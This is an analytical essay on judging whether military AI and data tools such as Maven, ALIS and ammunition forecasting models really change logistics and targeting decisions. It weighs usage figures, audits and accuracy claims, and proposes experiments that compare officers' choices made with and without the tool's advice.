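Mercury, one of the newer tools, estimates what a unit will consume from its actual mix of soldiers, vehicles and weapons. According to McLachlan, it takes minutes, where staff used to need hours. But someone has to type in the numbers and rerun the estimate whenever they change. A brigade might enter 90 percent of its vehicles as working in the morning and have only 70 percent working by nightfall. Mercury also contained no AI when McLachlan wrote. He sensibly proposes that units update their stock figures in Maven throughout the day and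 that Mercury recalculate from those, but this was still only a proposal at the time.

The Army's larger project is Next Generation Command and Control, a new set of connected hardware and software for commanders. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in July that the Army would extend the prototype beyond the two divisions testing it, though some parts might not go forward. DefenseScoop separately reported that the Government Accountability Office had found schedule and cost data lacking for the Army's network modernisation. An assessor should therefore check which reporting system a unit has now, instead of relying on the one it expects to receive.

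Sensors could remove all need to type in data. *Automating Reporting for Better AI* (Paddock and Kilbride, 2026) describes an imaginary truck that records its own faults and passes them on when it returns to base. Sensors would work well for measuring the fuel in a tank, but loose shells beside a gun are harder to track. Sensors can also break or drift out of calibration, so their readings would still need occasional physical checks.

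### Getting the data is only half the problem

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider access to data a bigger obstacle to an ammunition tool than writing the software. Access is partly a question of ownership, because transport companies, depots and artillery units often regard their figures as local administrative records. They hesitate to share the figures because outsiders might misunderstand them or find mistakes. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to open its data for AI use, though Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call the problem longstanding.

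Direct access to units' records mainly makes the tool's data more complete and more recent. If a platoon reports "No change" without counting its supplies, a direct connection to its spreadsheet sends the wrong number to headquarters faster. Access could eventually reduce errors too, because planners would notice impossible numbers and complain, but someone at the unit would still have to correct the records.

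A trial at the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys most of the US military's consumable supplies, suggests what better access can achieve. In *Transforming defense logistics planning*, Bella (2026) explains that the agency often sees only large, irregular orders. If the Army uses ten of some part every week but orders 130 each quarter, steady use looks like sudden jumps. The Army began sharing its consumption data for parts of the Bradley fighting vehicle. In simulations, forecasts for fast-moving items became 8 percent more accurate, but forecasts for almost 80 percent of items didn't improve.

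A new data feed can help with some parts but do little for others, which suggests that an assessor should find out which items it helps before accepting a claim about the whole supply system.

### ALIS: a tracker with a second set of books

A tool can be in full service and still have bad records. F-35 squadrons had to use the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), which tracked the fighter's parts and maintenance. The Government Accountability Office visited five F-35 locations for a report published in March 2020, and users at all five said that electronic records for parts were frequently incorrect, corrupt or missing.

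ALIS could therefore show that an aircraft should stay on the ground even when mechanics knew they had installed a part correctly. Squadron leaders sometimes flew the aircraft anyway. Staff kept parallel records and did much of the tracking by hand. One Air Force unit estimated that it spent more than 45,000 hours a year on extra tasks and workarounds caused by ALIS.

Squadrons had to use ALIS, but for some decisions they trusted their own records more. Log-in counts alone would not have shown this. An assessor who finds a private spreadsheet beside an official tool should ask which one people follow when the two disagree. Either may be wrong, so the assessor should also check them against the part itself.

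The Government Accountability Office also found that, after years of complaints about ALIS, the Pentagon had still not defined how well the system should perform or worked out how its faults affected the fleet's readiness.

The Pentagon announced in 2020 that the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN) would replace ALIS. It hoped to finish the change by the end of 2022, but missed that date and switched over gradually. The first new servers still ran ALIS software. Better servers can make a system faster and easier to move, but they don't restore missing records of parts.

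### What "74 percent accuracy" meant

Joint Munitions Command, which stores and ships ammunition for the US forces, has had much better results. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that the command's machine-learning tool, the Quarterly Resupply Model, predicted ammunition needs with 74 percent accuracy, compared with 25 percent for the existing Total Ammunition Management Information System, which handles units' ammunition requests and forecasts.

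The newspaper took its figures from a command statement, *Joint Munitions Command’s resupply model aims to revolutionize ammo logistics* (Feldman, 2025). The same figures had appeared five months earlier in *Joint Munitions Command updates AMC about key initiatives* (Wheaton, 2024), the command's account of a briefing to senior Army logisticians. Wheaton adds that the comparison covered almost 27,300 forecasts between January and August 2024. None of the three accounts defines "accuracy".

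LMI, the contractor that developed the model with the command, reports in *AI-Enabled Forecasting Transforms Munitions Stockpiling and Saves Millions of Dollars* that the models beat human forecasts in 74 percent of direct comparisons. On that reading, the figure is not the share of forecasts that were correct or close, as most readers would assume. The 25 percent would then be the comparisons that the human forecasts won, with the last 1 percent left for ties or rounding. The command's accounts don't confirm this reading, but it fits the numbers very well.

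A model can forecast supply needs more accurately than the units do and still be far off. If a base needs 100 crates of ammunition, its units forecast 300 and the model forecasts 290, the model's forecast is closer, but a base supplied according to it would still get nearly three times as much as it needs.

The human forecasts were also so high that almost any method that looked at past use would have beaten them. Thrasher (2021), in *Moving Munitions and Saving Money*, reports that units at one large supply point forecast a need for 22.1 million rifle rounds a year and drew about 8 million. The worst tenth of the forecasts that the command studied accounted for three-quarters of the total gap.

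The command had already tried such a method in an earlier version of the Quarterly Resupply Model, which averaged three years of past use and added 30 days of safety stock. In a trial at two large supply points that began in June 2020, that version reduced truck use by 37 percent and the weight of stored ammunition by 22 percent. The published accounts of the newer model don't compare it with this average, so readers can't tell from them how much the machine learning adds.

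A simple forecast can be hard to beat. Bella found that repeating past demand gave the Defense Logistics Agency 50 percent accuracy, three percentage points better than its published forecast. The published forecast was also biased 15 percent towards ordering too much, which an accuracy figure alone does not show.

LMI claims that the model reduced forecasting error by more than 40 percent, which would be a more useful result because it concerns the size of the mistakes. But LMI doesn't explain how it calculated the error, and it has an interest in presenting its work favourably.

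The model does pass one important test, because its output leads to an identifiable decision. It sets the stock level at which a base may need an extra shipment. By April 2025 it was running at 79 ammunition supply activities in the continental United States. However, the 27,300 forecasts come from before the command completed that rollout, and Feldman quotes an official as saying that attention would now turn to evaluating performance. Good results would be fewer shipments with no increase in shortages. Even those results would cover only training ammunition at American bases, where units know their training calendar months ahead. They wouldn't show that the model could predict how much a battery will fire in a war, or that anyone had counted the battery's remaining shells correctly.

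A high accuracy figure can mislead even when accuracy is clearly defined. The U.S. Army's *Sustainment Proactivity* describes a model for predicting convoy breakdowns. When its developers set it to give an alert only if a breakdown was at least 50 percent likely, its predictions that convoys would not fail were correct 87 percent of the time. But it never gave an alert, so it missed every breakdown. At a 10 percent threshold, it caught more breakdowns than at any other setting, with 54 false alarms. A commander whose priority is avoiding breakdowns might accept that many false alarms, but a maintenance crew might stop paying attention to the alerts.

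### When a language model summarises good data

Even when every stock figure is correct, a language model can make mistakes when turning the figures into a briefing. It might mix up M30 and M31 rockets, list shells on order as delivered, or leave out the time of the count.

Omissions are harder to notice. For the five batteries in the table, a model could write, "The brigade holds about 3,000 shells, and no battery has reported a critical shortage." That is a fair description of the tool's data, but it doesn't mention battery D, which has the fewest shells and hasn't reported anything.

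Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco try to limit such problems by giving language models narrow jobs, such as preparing versions of documents for allied forces. They warn that developers generally lack tools to detect AI failures automatically or to tell users when an output is more likely to be wrong. For supplies, it would be safer for ordinary software to calculate the totals and flag missing reports, and for the language model to write only the accompanying text.

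To test a summary, the assessor should first save a fixed set of records. Otherwise the stock may change during the test, and the assessor won't know whether a mistake came from the data or the model. A logistics officer reads the records and lists the facts a summary must include for the decision at hand. After the model writes its summary, a person checks every statement in it against the records to find false statements, then checks that it includes every fact on the list to find omissions.

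The records should include traps: a missing report, two counts that disagree, a "No change" entry, and one battery that reports in pallets while the others report in shells. The assessor should run each set several times, since a language model can give different answers to the same request. A second language model could do some of the marking, but it might make the same mistakes, so a person should check a sample of its work.

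A small test can't show that errors are rare. If 30 summaries of different situations contain no serious mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10 percent. (With no errors in *n* independent trials, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is roughly 3 ÷ *n*.) Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take 300 clean summaries, and at a 1 percent error rate, a headquarters that produces ten summaries a day would still get a bad one every ten days on average. The assessor has to repeat the test when the vendor changes the language model.

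## Weighing exercises, announcements and usage figures

Most people who want to know whether a headquarters relies on Maven cannot count the shells or read the orders, so they have to work from videos, exercise reports, contracts, speeches and user counts. Most of this evidence is favourable, because armed forces and vendors choose what to publish. It helps to ask how likely each piece of evidence would be if the tool had never changed a decision. A press release about a new licence, for instance, would look the same whether or not it had.

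### Demonstrations and exercises

Palantir's 2023 video of a planned AI assistant was evidence only of what the company hoped to sell. A demonstration of working software is slightly stronger evidence, because the function exists. In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated Maven at a Palantir event and went from a target on the screen to a choice of weapon in a few clicks. "When we started this, it literally took hours", he said, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

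A former senior defence official quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* was less impressed, calling the video an "extended Palantir commercial" and complaining that viewers wrongly concluded that AI was running the war in the Middle East. In a demonstration, the presenter chooses the data, the target and the route through the menus, so an assessor would learn more from watching a tired captain use Maven on a night shift with one data feed down.

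Exercises are harder to stage-manage. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes soldiers using a detection tool to find training equipment at bases in North Carolina and Nevada. They sent targets to an artillery brigade in Nevada, which fired live rounds, and a B-52 dropped live bombs in North Carolina. So the connections between the headquarters, the guns and the aircraft worked during the exercise. But a mistake on a training range does far less harm than one in a war, and the staff faced no real enemy.

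Exercises can also produce evidence against a tool. Probasco reports that operators switched off Maven's algorithms when they noticed accuracy falling. They must have been checking the output against something else, which speaks well of them. But a log showing Maven in use that day might not show that part of its AI was off.

### Twenty people against two thousand

CSIS calls a comparison of two targeting cells, the teams that process targets for attack, the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity gains. In 2024 Probasco wrote that the XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, had shown it could match the time-critical targeting cell from Operation Iraqi Freedom, which began in 2003. Time-critical targets are those that may soon move or disappear. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the Iraq cell drew on more than 2,000 staff.

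It is hard to tell what the comparison measured. Matching the older cell's performance could mean handling as many targets a day, approving each one as quickly or making no more mistakes. Probasco gives no performance figure for either cell and cites no document for the claim. The soldiers, officials and contractors she interviewed knew the system well, but many had a stake in its success.

The conditions also differed. The Iraq cell worked during an invasion, against real enemies who hid among civilians, and a bad strike could kill people. The corps demonstrated its abilities against practice targets in the Scarlet Dragon exercises.

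The headcounts may not cover the same kinds of work. The 20 people worked in the targeting cell itself, but the figure of more than 2,000 probably includes much of the operations centre around the Iraq cell. If so, a fair comparison would also count the analysts, network staff and Palantir engineers who supported the corps's 20. Satellites and communications also improved in the two decades between the cells, so even a team without Maven might have needed fewer people by 2023. The corps could have isolated Maven's contribution by giving the same targets to two similar teams, only one with the software, and counting everyone who helped.

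The comparison supports the claim that, in exercises, a small team with Maven could take targets through the whole process from detection to firing. It doesn't show that a wartime headquarters could do without 99 percent of its targeting staff, and it has nothing to do with supplies.

Corps officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that their targeting team had processed 55 targets a day in support of a contingency operation, according to GAO's April 2025 audit, *Defense Command and Control*. They believed that better AI could raise the number to 5,000. Army leaders hope for 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Of these figures, only the 55 a day had been achieved in an operation. It doesn't prove that Maven fell short, because the team may not have needed to process more targets.

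### Contracts, memos and milestones

A contract is evidence that somebody expects to use the software. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon signed a five-year contract for Maven in May 2024, worth up to $480 million and initially covering five combatant commands. A year later it raised the spending limit to nearly $1.3 billion in anticipation of future demand.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) includes a table of American defence projects that marks the use of language models in each as "explicit" or "inferred". Maven's 2024 contract is marked "inferred". Claude did come to supply Maven's language-model functions, so the inference was right, but nobody could have established it from the contract alone.

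In the March 2026 memo, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered Maven to become a program of record, set a deadline of the end of September, and gave officials almost two dozen instructions. For example, Stanley's office was to take over Maven's management from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, and the Army was to handle future contracts. Feinberg allowed the Pentagon's research office to adjust the timetable if a task would disrupt service to users.

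As of late October 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation that the Pentagon met the deadline. This matters little to an assessor, because staff who relied on Maven in August would be unlikely to stop using it over late paperwork. Feinberg also promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" under the new arrangement. Published test results would be far more useful to an assessor than the designation.

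DefenseScoop asked all 11 combatant commands about the change. Most said little or referred questions to the Pentagon, which declined to comment, citing operational security. Transportation Command, which moves US forces and supplies around the world and has built several wartime apps, described Maven as one of several tools it uses, which is more informative than most official statements about the system.

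NATO has its own version of Maven. NATO (2026) announced that the system had reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June. NATO's communications agency confirmed that it met all the requirements of Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations, and a security board separately cleared it for NATO's classified network. Staff are therefore allowed to use it on missions. But the milestone is only technical. The announcement describes further rollout to subordinate headquarters as a future step, and gives no example of a commander making a different decision because of the system.

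It does describe one use in an exercise, STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026, where Maven automated the writing of the exercise script and the responses of the opposing forces. That probably saved the organisers a lot of work, but it is not the same as advising the commander the exercise was meant to train.

Training courses are a slightly better sign of use, because armies try not to waste classroom time. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, 2026) describes plans for an eight-hour operator course and for teaching Maven in the core curriculum of the Army's staff college. The official in charge of the training plan said the Army was fielding Maven so fast that it needed to deliver training as quickly as possible. Some soldiers therefore probably had the tool before they had a standard course on it.

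Stenson also writes that the Army is moving to designate Maven a "system of record". The article appeared the day after Feinberg signed his memo, so the intended term may have been "program of record". The difference matters to anyone checking stock figures, because only designation as a system of record would settle which figure to use when Maven and another database disagree.

Another course teaches instructors to build applications in Maven. The U.S. Army's *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills* describes the hope that staff officers will build their own tools for briefings and planning. An assessor could ask the graduates six months later which of their applications still run and who would complain if one disappeared.

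### How many people use Maven?

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told a House committee in 2024 that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users, according to Newsmax. CSIS gives a figure of more than 20,000 for May 2025. It then applies Palantir's claim that the number had doubled every six months, which makes two doublings in a year:

20,000 × 2 × 2 = 80,000

The arithmetic is right, but the growth rate comes from the company that sells the software. An official figure from May 2026 is much lower. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee that Maven had over 50,000 users. Growth from 20,000 to 50,000 in a year means the number doubled in about nine months.

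Sankar's figure also fits badly with the growth rate Palantir claimed. If the number of users doubled every six months to reach 20,000 in May 2025, there were about 5,000 in May 2024 and 11,000 at the end of that year. Either growth was slower than that or people were using different definitions of a user.

Stanley adds that the number of users had quadrupled, but doesn't say since when. If it rose to 50,000, it started at about 12,500, fewer than Maven reportedly had in May 2025. The increase may cover more than a year, or he may have been counting something else, such as people active in a given week.

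None of these figures separates regular users from people who opened an account and stopped using it. The Marine Corps has published a more useful count because it covers actual users in a stated period. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some 5,500 Marines used the system in the month before a training summit in August 2026. That is around 3 percent of the active-duty force, though most Marines don't work in a headquarters and have no reason to log in.

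Even this count of 5,500 may include people who opened Maven only to fill in a form, because by then the Marine Corps had ordered its units to file routine reports through it. In October 2026 a new licence made accounts available throughout the service, so user numbers are likely to rise after that. A jump in accounts that winter would mostly reflect the licence.

### Twenty billion tokens

Maven's heaviest known use came during the 38-day air campaign against Iran in 2026. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, a Pentagon spokesperson said that usage rose month to month by 38 percent on the unclassified version and 89 percent on the classified one. It isn't clear whether "usage" meant log-ins, hours or something else.

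The spokesperson also gave figures in tokens, the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. Breaking Defense mistakenly calls them mathematical operations. Peak daily use rose by 4,425 percent, and at one point Maven processed about 20 billion tokens in a day. If that was the new peak, the earlier peak was around 440 million.

Much of the 20 billion tokens a day probably came from software working through documents automatically rather than from people typing questions. Breaking Defense estimates that a heavy individual user of a commercial chatbot might get through 250,000 tokens a day. It would take 80,000 such users to reach 20 billion, well above Stanley's figure for the total number of Maven users. Terrill reports that, according to officials, Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. At roughly 600 tokens a page, reading them all once would use 3.6 billion tokens,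 whether or not anyone looked at the results.

Token use can rise a lot without changing a decision. Suppose a brigade requests ammunition once a day, and an AI agent summarises the stock reports just before the deadline. If someone then sets the agent to update every ten minutes, it will produce 144 summaries a day and use about 144 times as many tokens, but the logistics officer will still send one request, possibly for the same number of shells. War also increases token use, because there are more reports to summarise and more people on the night shift. But a single low-stock alert could change an order while using very few tokens.

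The 89 percent rise is still some evidence of real use, because military staffs do their most sensitive war planning on classified networks and people in the middle of a war have little time for software that doesn't help them. Stanley told a conference that US forces used Maven to conduct strikes on 13,000 targets. Given all this, Maven was almost certainly part of the targeting process. How far it changed the choice of targets is much less certain. When Breaking Defense asked what the AI activity was producing, the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from the conflict.

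Claims about speed are no easier to check. In his written statement, Stanley credits Maven and a related data platform with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Elsewhere he writes that the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region fell "from weeks to hours". He may have been describing different steps. An assessor can't use either figure without knowing where each measurement started and ended.

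These figures don't measure whether the decisions were good. On the first day of the campaign, a strike killed at least 175 people at a school next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, reportedly because the intelligence was outdated. The report doesn't establish whether Maven contributed to that error.

### When the old way of working stops

A new tool is much harder to ignore once a headquarters gives up its old spreadsheets. The Marine Corps has gone some way towards this with the Operational Data Integration Nexus, or ODIN, a reporting application inside Maven. (It is unrelated to the F-35 system of the same name.) From 7 July 2026, all Marine units had to use ODIN to report their operations and activities, according to Terrill (2026) in *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*. Marines used to write situation reports as documents, which each headquarters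 then compiled and passed on. Now they enter structured data, and the software combines the entries on a dashboard for commanders.

If units obey the order, Maven has become part of how Marine headquarters learn what their units are doing. That is much better evidence of use than a licence, though it covers only the first stage of the decision pipeline. F-35 squadrons also had to use ALIS, but they kept their own records alongside it. An assessor should ask whether Marine commanders still want a written report or a phone call, and which decisions they make from the dashboard. The switch to structured data could also lose information. If a battery has 400 shells but half of them got wet, a written report might explain that, while a form with one box for the quantity would show only the 400.

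In September 2026, Stanley made the broader claim that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). If headquarters really have switched those systems off, their staffs have nothing to go back to. But published accounts of the remark don't list the systems, and his count varies. In March he spoke of "eight or nine" systems, and in May of eight disconnected screens.

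"Replaced" is also ambiguous. The Pentagon may have shut the old systems down, or they may still be running and sending data to Maven while fewer people look at them directly. Stenson names one possible example, the Army's Command Post Computing Environment. Maven is meant to automate some of its tasks. A list of shutdown dates and cancelled maintenance contracts would show which is true. Members of Congress could reasonably ask for one before paying for both the old systems and the new.

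At the same event, Stanley said the war with Iran had highlighted the need for better visibility into the Pentagon's munitions inventory, according to ExecutiveGov. This is more informative about supply decisions than the token count, because the official responsible for Maven was acknowledging a gap in what the Pentagon knew about its ammunition after the system's busiest period.

The most relevant public example for supplies is in the GAO audit. Central Command officials told the auditors that planners used to collect information separately from operations and logistics staff, then combine it in documents and slides to see whether a plan was feasible. During a series of experiments, the office Stanley later led connected two large data systems so that planners could see a possible supply problem while working on a plan and adjust the plan immediately. GAO reports that some combatant commands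 have adopted this.

This account identifies the work that changed, who does it and what they did before. It also suggests how the tool could alter a choice. For example, a planner who sees that fuel won't reach a unit in time could pick another route. But the account gives no count of the plans that planners changed, and no example of one.

Ukraine's Delta provides wartime evidence from outside the United States. Delta is a shared battlefield map that combines reports from drones, satellites and soldiers, and its developers have since added AI that recognises military equipment in video. Ukrainian troops were already using it in 2022, before their government formally approved it in February 2023. In December 2022 Ukraine's computer emergency team warned that hackers were sending Delta's users malicious software disguised as a security update. This is good evidence that soldiers relied on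 the map, because hackers were unlikely to target a system nobody used and, unlike a press release, the attack was not arranged by Delta's developers. But it can't show whether the AI features affected soldiers' decisions.

### What auditors found about progress

An audit should be a good way to check official claims, but auditors need something to measure against. Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control is the Pentagon's effort to connect command systems across the services and with allies. It began in 2019, and the Pentagon requested more than $1.4 billion for it in fiscal year 2025. After more than two years of work, including interviews with officials from all 11 combatant commands, GAO found that the Pentagon had no framework for tracking the effort's progress. Officials at several commands could not explain how their projects contributed to the larger effort. Some said the Pentagon's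 guidance documents had not changed how they thought about command and control.

The successes that officials reported to GAO illustrate the lack of agreed measures. The XVIII Airborne Corps said it had made 62 software updates in ten months, resulting in a "600 percent improvement in software efficiency", but the audit doesn't explain what that means. Central Command said the number of targets it could identify and act on in a day had increased tenfold. That is clearer, but it only describes capacity.

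These findings suggest that when officials claimed success in this period, they often had no agreed baseline to compare it with, but they don't show that commanders ignore the tools. The Pentagon accepted two of GAO's three recommendations and partly accepted the other. The audit predates the war with Iran, so practice may have improved since.

### Combining the evidence

Each piece of evidence so far is weak, ambiguous or about something other than supplies. An assessor still has to reach a judgement, and can use likelihood ratios to do so. The ratio for a piece of evidence is the chance of seeing it if the tool is incorporated, divided by the chance of seeing it if the tool is not. Evidence with a ratio of 1 doesn't help the assessor decide. A ratio above 1 favours incorporation, more strongly the higher it is, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

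The assessor starts with odds based on what is known about similar tools, then multiplies them by each ratio in turn. Suppose the assessor wants to know whether Maven is incorporated in one brigade's daily ammunition request, and about one in five similar tools turns out to be incorporated in this way. The starting odds are then 1 to 4, or 0.25. All the values below are invented.

| Evidence | Chance if incorporated | Chance if not | Ratio | Odds afterwards |
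|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brigade has Maven licences | 96% | 80% | 1.2 | 0.30 |
| Log-ins rise during an exercise | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| The logistics officer no longer keeps the old stock spreadsheet | 60% | 15% | 4 | 1.8 |

To turn odds into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds:

1.8 ÷ (1 + 1.8) = 0.64, or 64 percent

Licences and log-ins raise the probability only from 20 to 31 percent. Most of the increase comes from the abandoned spreadsheet, because a staff that didn't depend on Maven would rarely give up its alternative. If the assessor instead finds the spreadsheet still in daily use, the ratio on the same assumptions is 40 ÷ 85, or about 0.47, and the probability drops to 17 percent, slightly below the initial 20 percent.

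The assessor can multiply the ratios in this way only if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another, both when the tool is incorporated and when it is not. Otherwise the assessor counts the same information more than once. Suppose Stanley says that staffs depend on Maven, the assessor gives this statement a ratio of 1.5, and five news articles report it. Counting each article separately gives a combined ratio of 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6. That would raise the probability from 20 to 65 percent, about as far as all the evidence in the table does. Counting the statement once raises it to 27 percent.

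This happens easily with Maven. ExecutiveGov's account of the replaced systems is based on Defense One's report of the same speech by Stanley. Reuters, DefenseScoop and Bloomberg (in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026) all saw Feinberg's memo. Having three reports makes it nearly certain that the memo is genuine, but doesn't add to what the memo shows about use. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but offers no test results to support this. Terrill then quotes the sentence to explain what Maven does.

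Different statements by one official aren't independent either. Stanley has said that the software has 50,000 users, speeds up targeting and has replaced other systems. He once led Project Maven, his office now manages the software, and he was asking Congress to support its expansion. If his office's data are flattering, or if he is an optimist, all three claims could be too favourable for the same reason. After hearing the first, an assessor shouldn't be very surprised by the others, so their likelihood ratios should be closer to 1.

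A second source adds more if it comes from someone who would have noticed an error in the first and had no reason to keep quiet. In a supply case, that source might be the ammunition sergeant who receives the requests, or a depot's delivery records. Admissions against the speaker's interest, such as the deputy commander's "C" for Maven or Stanley's remark about munitions, also deserve more weight.

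The method's weakness is that assessors have to choose the numbers themselves. No published study gives the ratio for an abandoned spreadsheet, and sensible assessors could easily disagree about it. They should write down their values before looking at the evidence, then test how much the answer depends on them. Lowering the spreadsheet's ratio from 4 to 2, for example, lowers the final probability from 64 to 47 percent. A difference that large would justify going back to the brigade to ask why the logistics officer gave up the spreadsheet. Maven may have made it unnecessary, or the sergeant who maintained it may have been posted elsewhere.

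## Testing whether the tool's advice changes decisions

If a logistics officer gives up the old spreadsheet, the staff probably depends on Maven for its figures, but that doesn't show that Maven changes what anyone orders. If the tool recommends sending 400 shells and the officer orders 400, the officer may have followed the advice or may have been about to order 400 anyway. To tell which, an assessor needs to know what the officer would have ordered without the tool. Asking afterwards helps little, because people are bad at remembering what they thought before they saw an answer. The assessor therefore has to arrange a comparison, which usually requires someone inside the headquarters.

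### Recording the first choice

The most direct method is to have the officer write down a choice, then show the tool's advice and record the final decision. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used this method in an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet looked at ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to say whether each was friendly or hostile. The survey then usually showed a recommendation attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the cadet could keep or change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

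According to the paper's summary tables, the cadets changed their answer in 14 percent of the trials with advice, and the public in 23 percent. The discussion section gives lower rates, 6.5 and 11.6 percent, apparently calculated on a different base. The cadets switched less in both sets of figures, but the difference between the sets is a good reason to state exactly what a switching rate is a percentage of.

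Cadets also switched more often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent of the time) than when it described the adviser as still in testing (4.6 percent). It made little difference whether they thought the advice came from a human or an algorithm. An assessor should introduce the tool to officers in the same words their headquarters normally uses, since a more flattering description could raise the switching rate.

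In about one trial in nine, the cadets received no advice and had no chance to revise their answer, so the experiment can't show how many would have changed their minds after a second look alone. A headquarters can measure this by asking officers to reconsider some of their choices without advice.

Having officers record their own choice before they see the tool's recommendation takes perhaps a minute per decision, but it may affect their behaviour. An officer who has written down 400 shells may stick to that number out of pride, while another may think harder than usual because someone will check. A busy officer may look at the recommendation first and enter it as his or her own choice. The software can prevent that by hiding the recommendation until the officer has entered a choice. The method suits decisions with short answers, such as a quantity or a route, much better than a plan that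 ten people develop over two days.

### Two hundred orders

Suppose a headquarters records 200 ammunition orders in this way, with the following invented results:

| What happened | Orders |
|---|---|
| The tool's recommendation matched the officer's first choice | 150 |
| It differed, and the officer switched to it | 30 |
| It differed, and the officer kept the first choice | 20 |

The advice changed 30 of 200 decisions, or 15 percent. The tool and the officer disagreed in 50 of the 200, so officers followed contrary advice 60 percent of the time. Both figures are needed. At another headquarters, the tool might disagree with officers in only 10 of 200 decisions, and they might switch in 9 of them. Those officers would follow 90 percent of the contrary advice, but it would change only 4.5 percent of their decisions.

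With 200 orders, the 15 percent has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The 60 percent is based on only 50 cases, so its margin is about 14 points. These margins are too narrow if two officers made all the decisions, because the results may reflect their habits.

Some of the officers' 30 switches might have happened without the tool. If officers who reconsider without advice change 4 percent of their choices, about 2 of the 50 choices would have changed anyway, which leaves 28 switches due to the tool. The true number could be lower, because the tool and the officer probably disagree most often about difficult cases, where people are also more likely to change their minds on their own.

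The assessor must define a switch before the trial starts. Moving from 400 shells to 402 shouldn't count, so the threshold might be one truckload. Officers also compromise. If the officer's first choice is 400, the tool recommends 300 and the final order is 350, the officer has moved halfway:

Share of the gap closed = (400 − 350) ÷ (400 − 300) = 0.5

It is worth recording this share for every disagreement, because a simple count treats a compromise as either a full switch or none.

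A switch also has to survive the rest of the process, since a supply cap can leave the delivery unchanged. The assessor should therefore compare the final choice with the order that went out. (Whether the switches made the orders better is a separate question.)

### When the tool only saves time

If the tool's recommendation matched the first choice in all 200 cases, its advice would have changed no decisions, and the tool would fail the last condition for being incorporated. It could still be worth buying if it let the staff reach the same decisions with less work.

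The assessor should measure elapsed time and staff hours separately. Suppose four people used to spend two hours together on a request, for a total of eight staff hours. With the tool, one person finishes in 90 minutes, so elapsed time falls by a quarter and staff hours by about 80 percent. But if two people elsewhere now spend two hours each correcting the tool's data, the total is 5.5 staff hours, a reduction of only about 30 percent. The count should include those two people and any contractors who keep the software running.

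A faster process doesn't always get ammunition to the guns sooner. If division collects requests at noon, finishing the brigade's request at nine instead of eleven doesn't change the delivery. The brigade gains only if it uses the extra time, for example to wait for a later stock count.

CSIS reports that Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first director, said that before such tools people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. This sounds like a rough impression, but a headquarters could measure its own split before and after the tool arrives by asking staff at random moments what they are doing. If the share spent on analysis rises, it could then check whether staff compare more options or just finish earlier.

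Speed can also change a decision by making a new option possible. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that one of them saw General Tommy Franks grow frustrated during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Some targets his staff already had on file had suddenly become urgent, but under the planning cycle he had to wait three or four days to strike them. A record of first and final choices would miss this kind of change, since commanders seldom write down an option they know their staff can't carry out in time. The headquarters could instead record the requests it rejects as too late and see whether their number falls.

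### Options the officer never sees

The tool may have influenced the officer before the first choice. If the officer reads the stock figures on the tool's screen and writes down 400, and the tool then recommends 400, the assessor records agreement, but one wrong stock figure may have produced both numbers. A staff that gets all its supply information from the tool may rarely disagree with it, so the test may count the fewest changed decisions among the staffs that the tool influences most.

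Lists of options cause a similar problem. CSIS describes how Maven proposes and ranks aircraft and other weapons for a strike. An officer who picks the second option may appear independent of the tool without ever having considered an aircraft that wasn't on the list. For a convoy, the software might show three routes and leave out a fourth that a local driver would have chosen. An exercise can test this by giving half the officers the tool's short list and the other half every feasible route, then comparing their choices.

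If the software drafts the order, as the proposed ammunition tool would, the officer may not make an initial choice that an assessor could record. To measure the draft's influence, the assessor could give all officers the same stock reports, then give some the completed draft and others a blank form. If officers with the draft order 400 shells on average and those with the blank form order 320, the draft has added 80 shells to the average order, even though no officer changed an earlier choice.

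Summaries can have the same effect further up the chain of command. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a reprint of a BBC report, notes that officials often used Maven's technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors, according to someone who had seen Palantir demonstrate the system. A commander who reads only such a brief can't consider a fact that the language model left out, and neither the commander nor the assessor would see any advice to accept or reject.

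### Comparing decisions with and without the tool

Timestamps are the easiest evidence to get because the software probably records them already. If an officer wrote an order before the tool produced its recommendation, the recommendation can't have influenced the order. A change made after the recommendation is much weaker evidence that the tool influenced the officer. If the recommendation appears at 6:05 and the officer changes the order at 6:10, both may be responses to a stock report that arrived at 6:00. The assessor needs the times of the officer's first draft and signature, and a saved copy of what the screen showed at the time.

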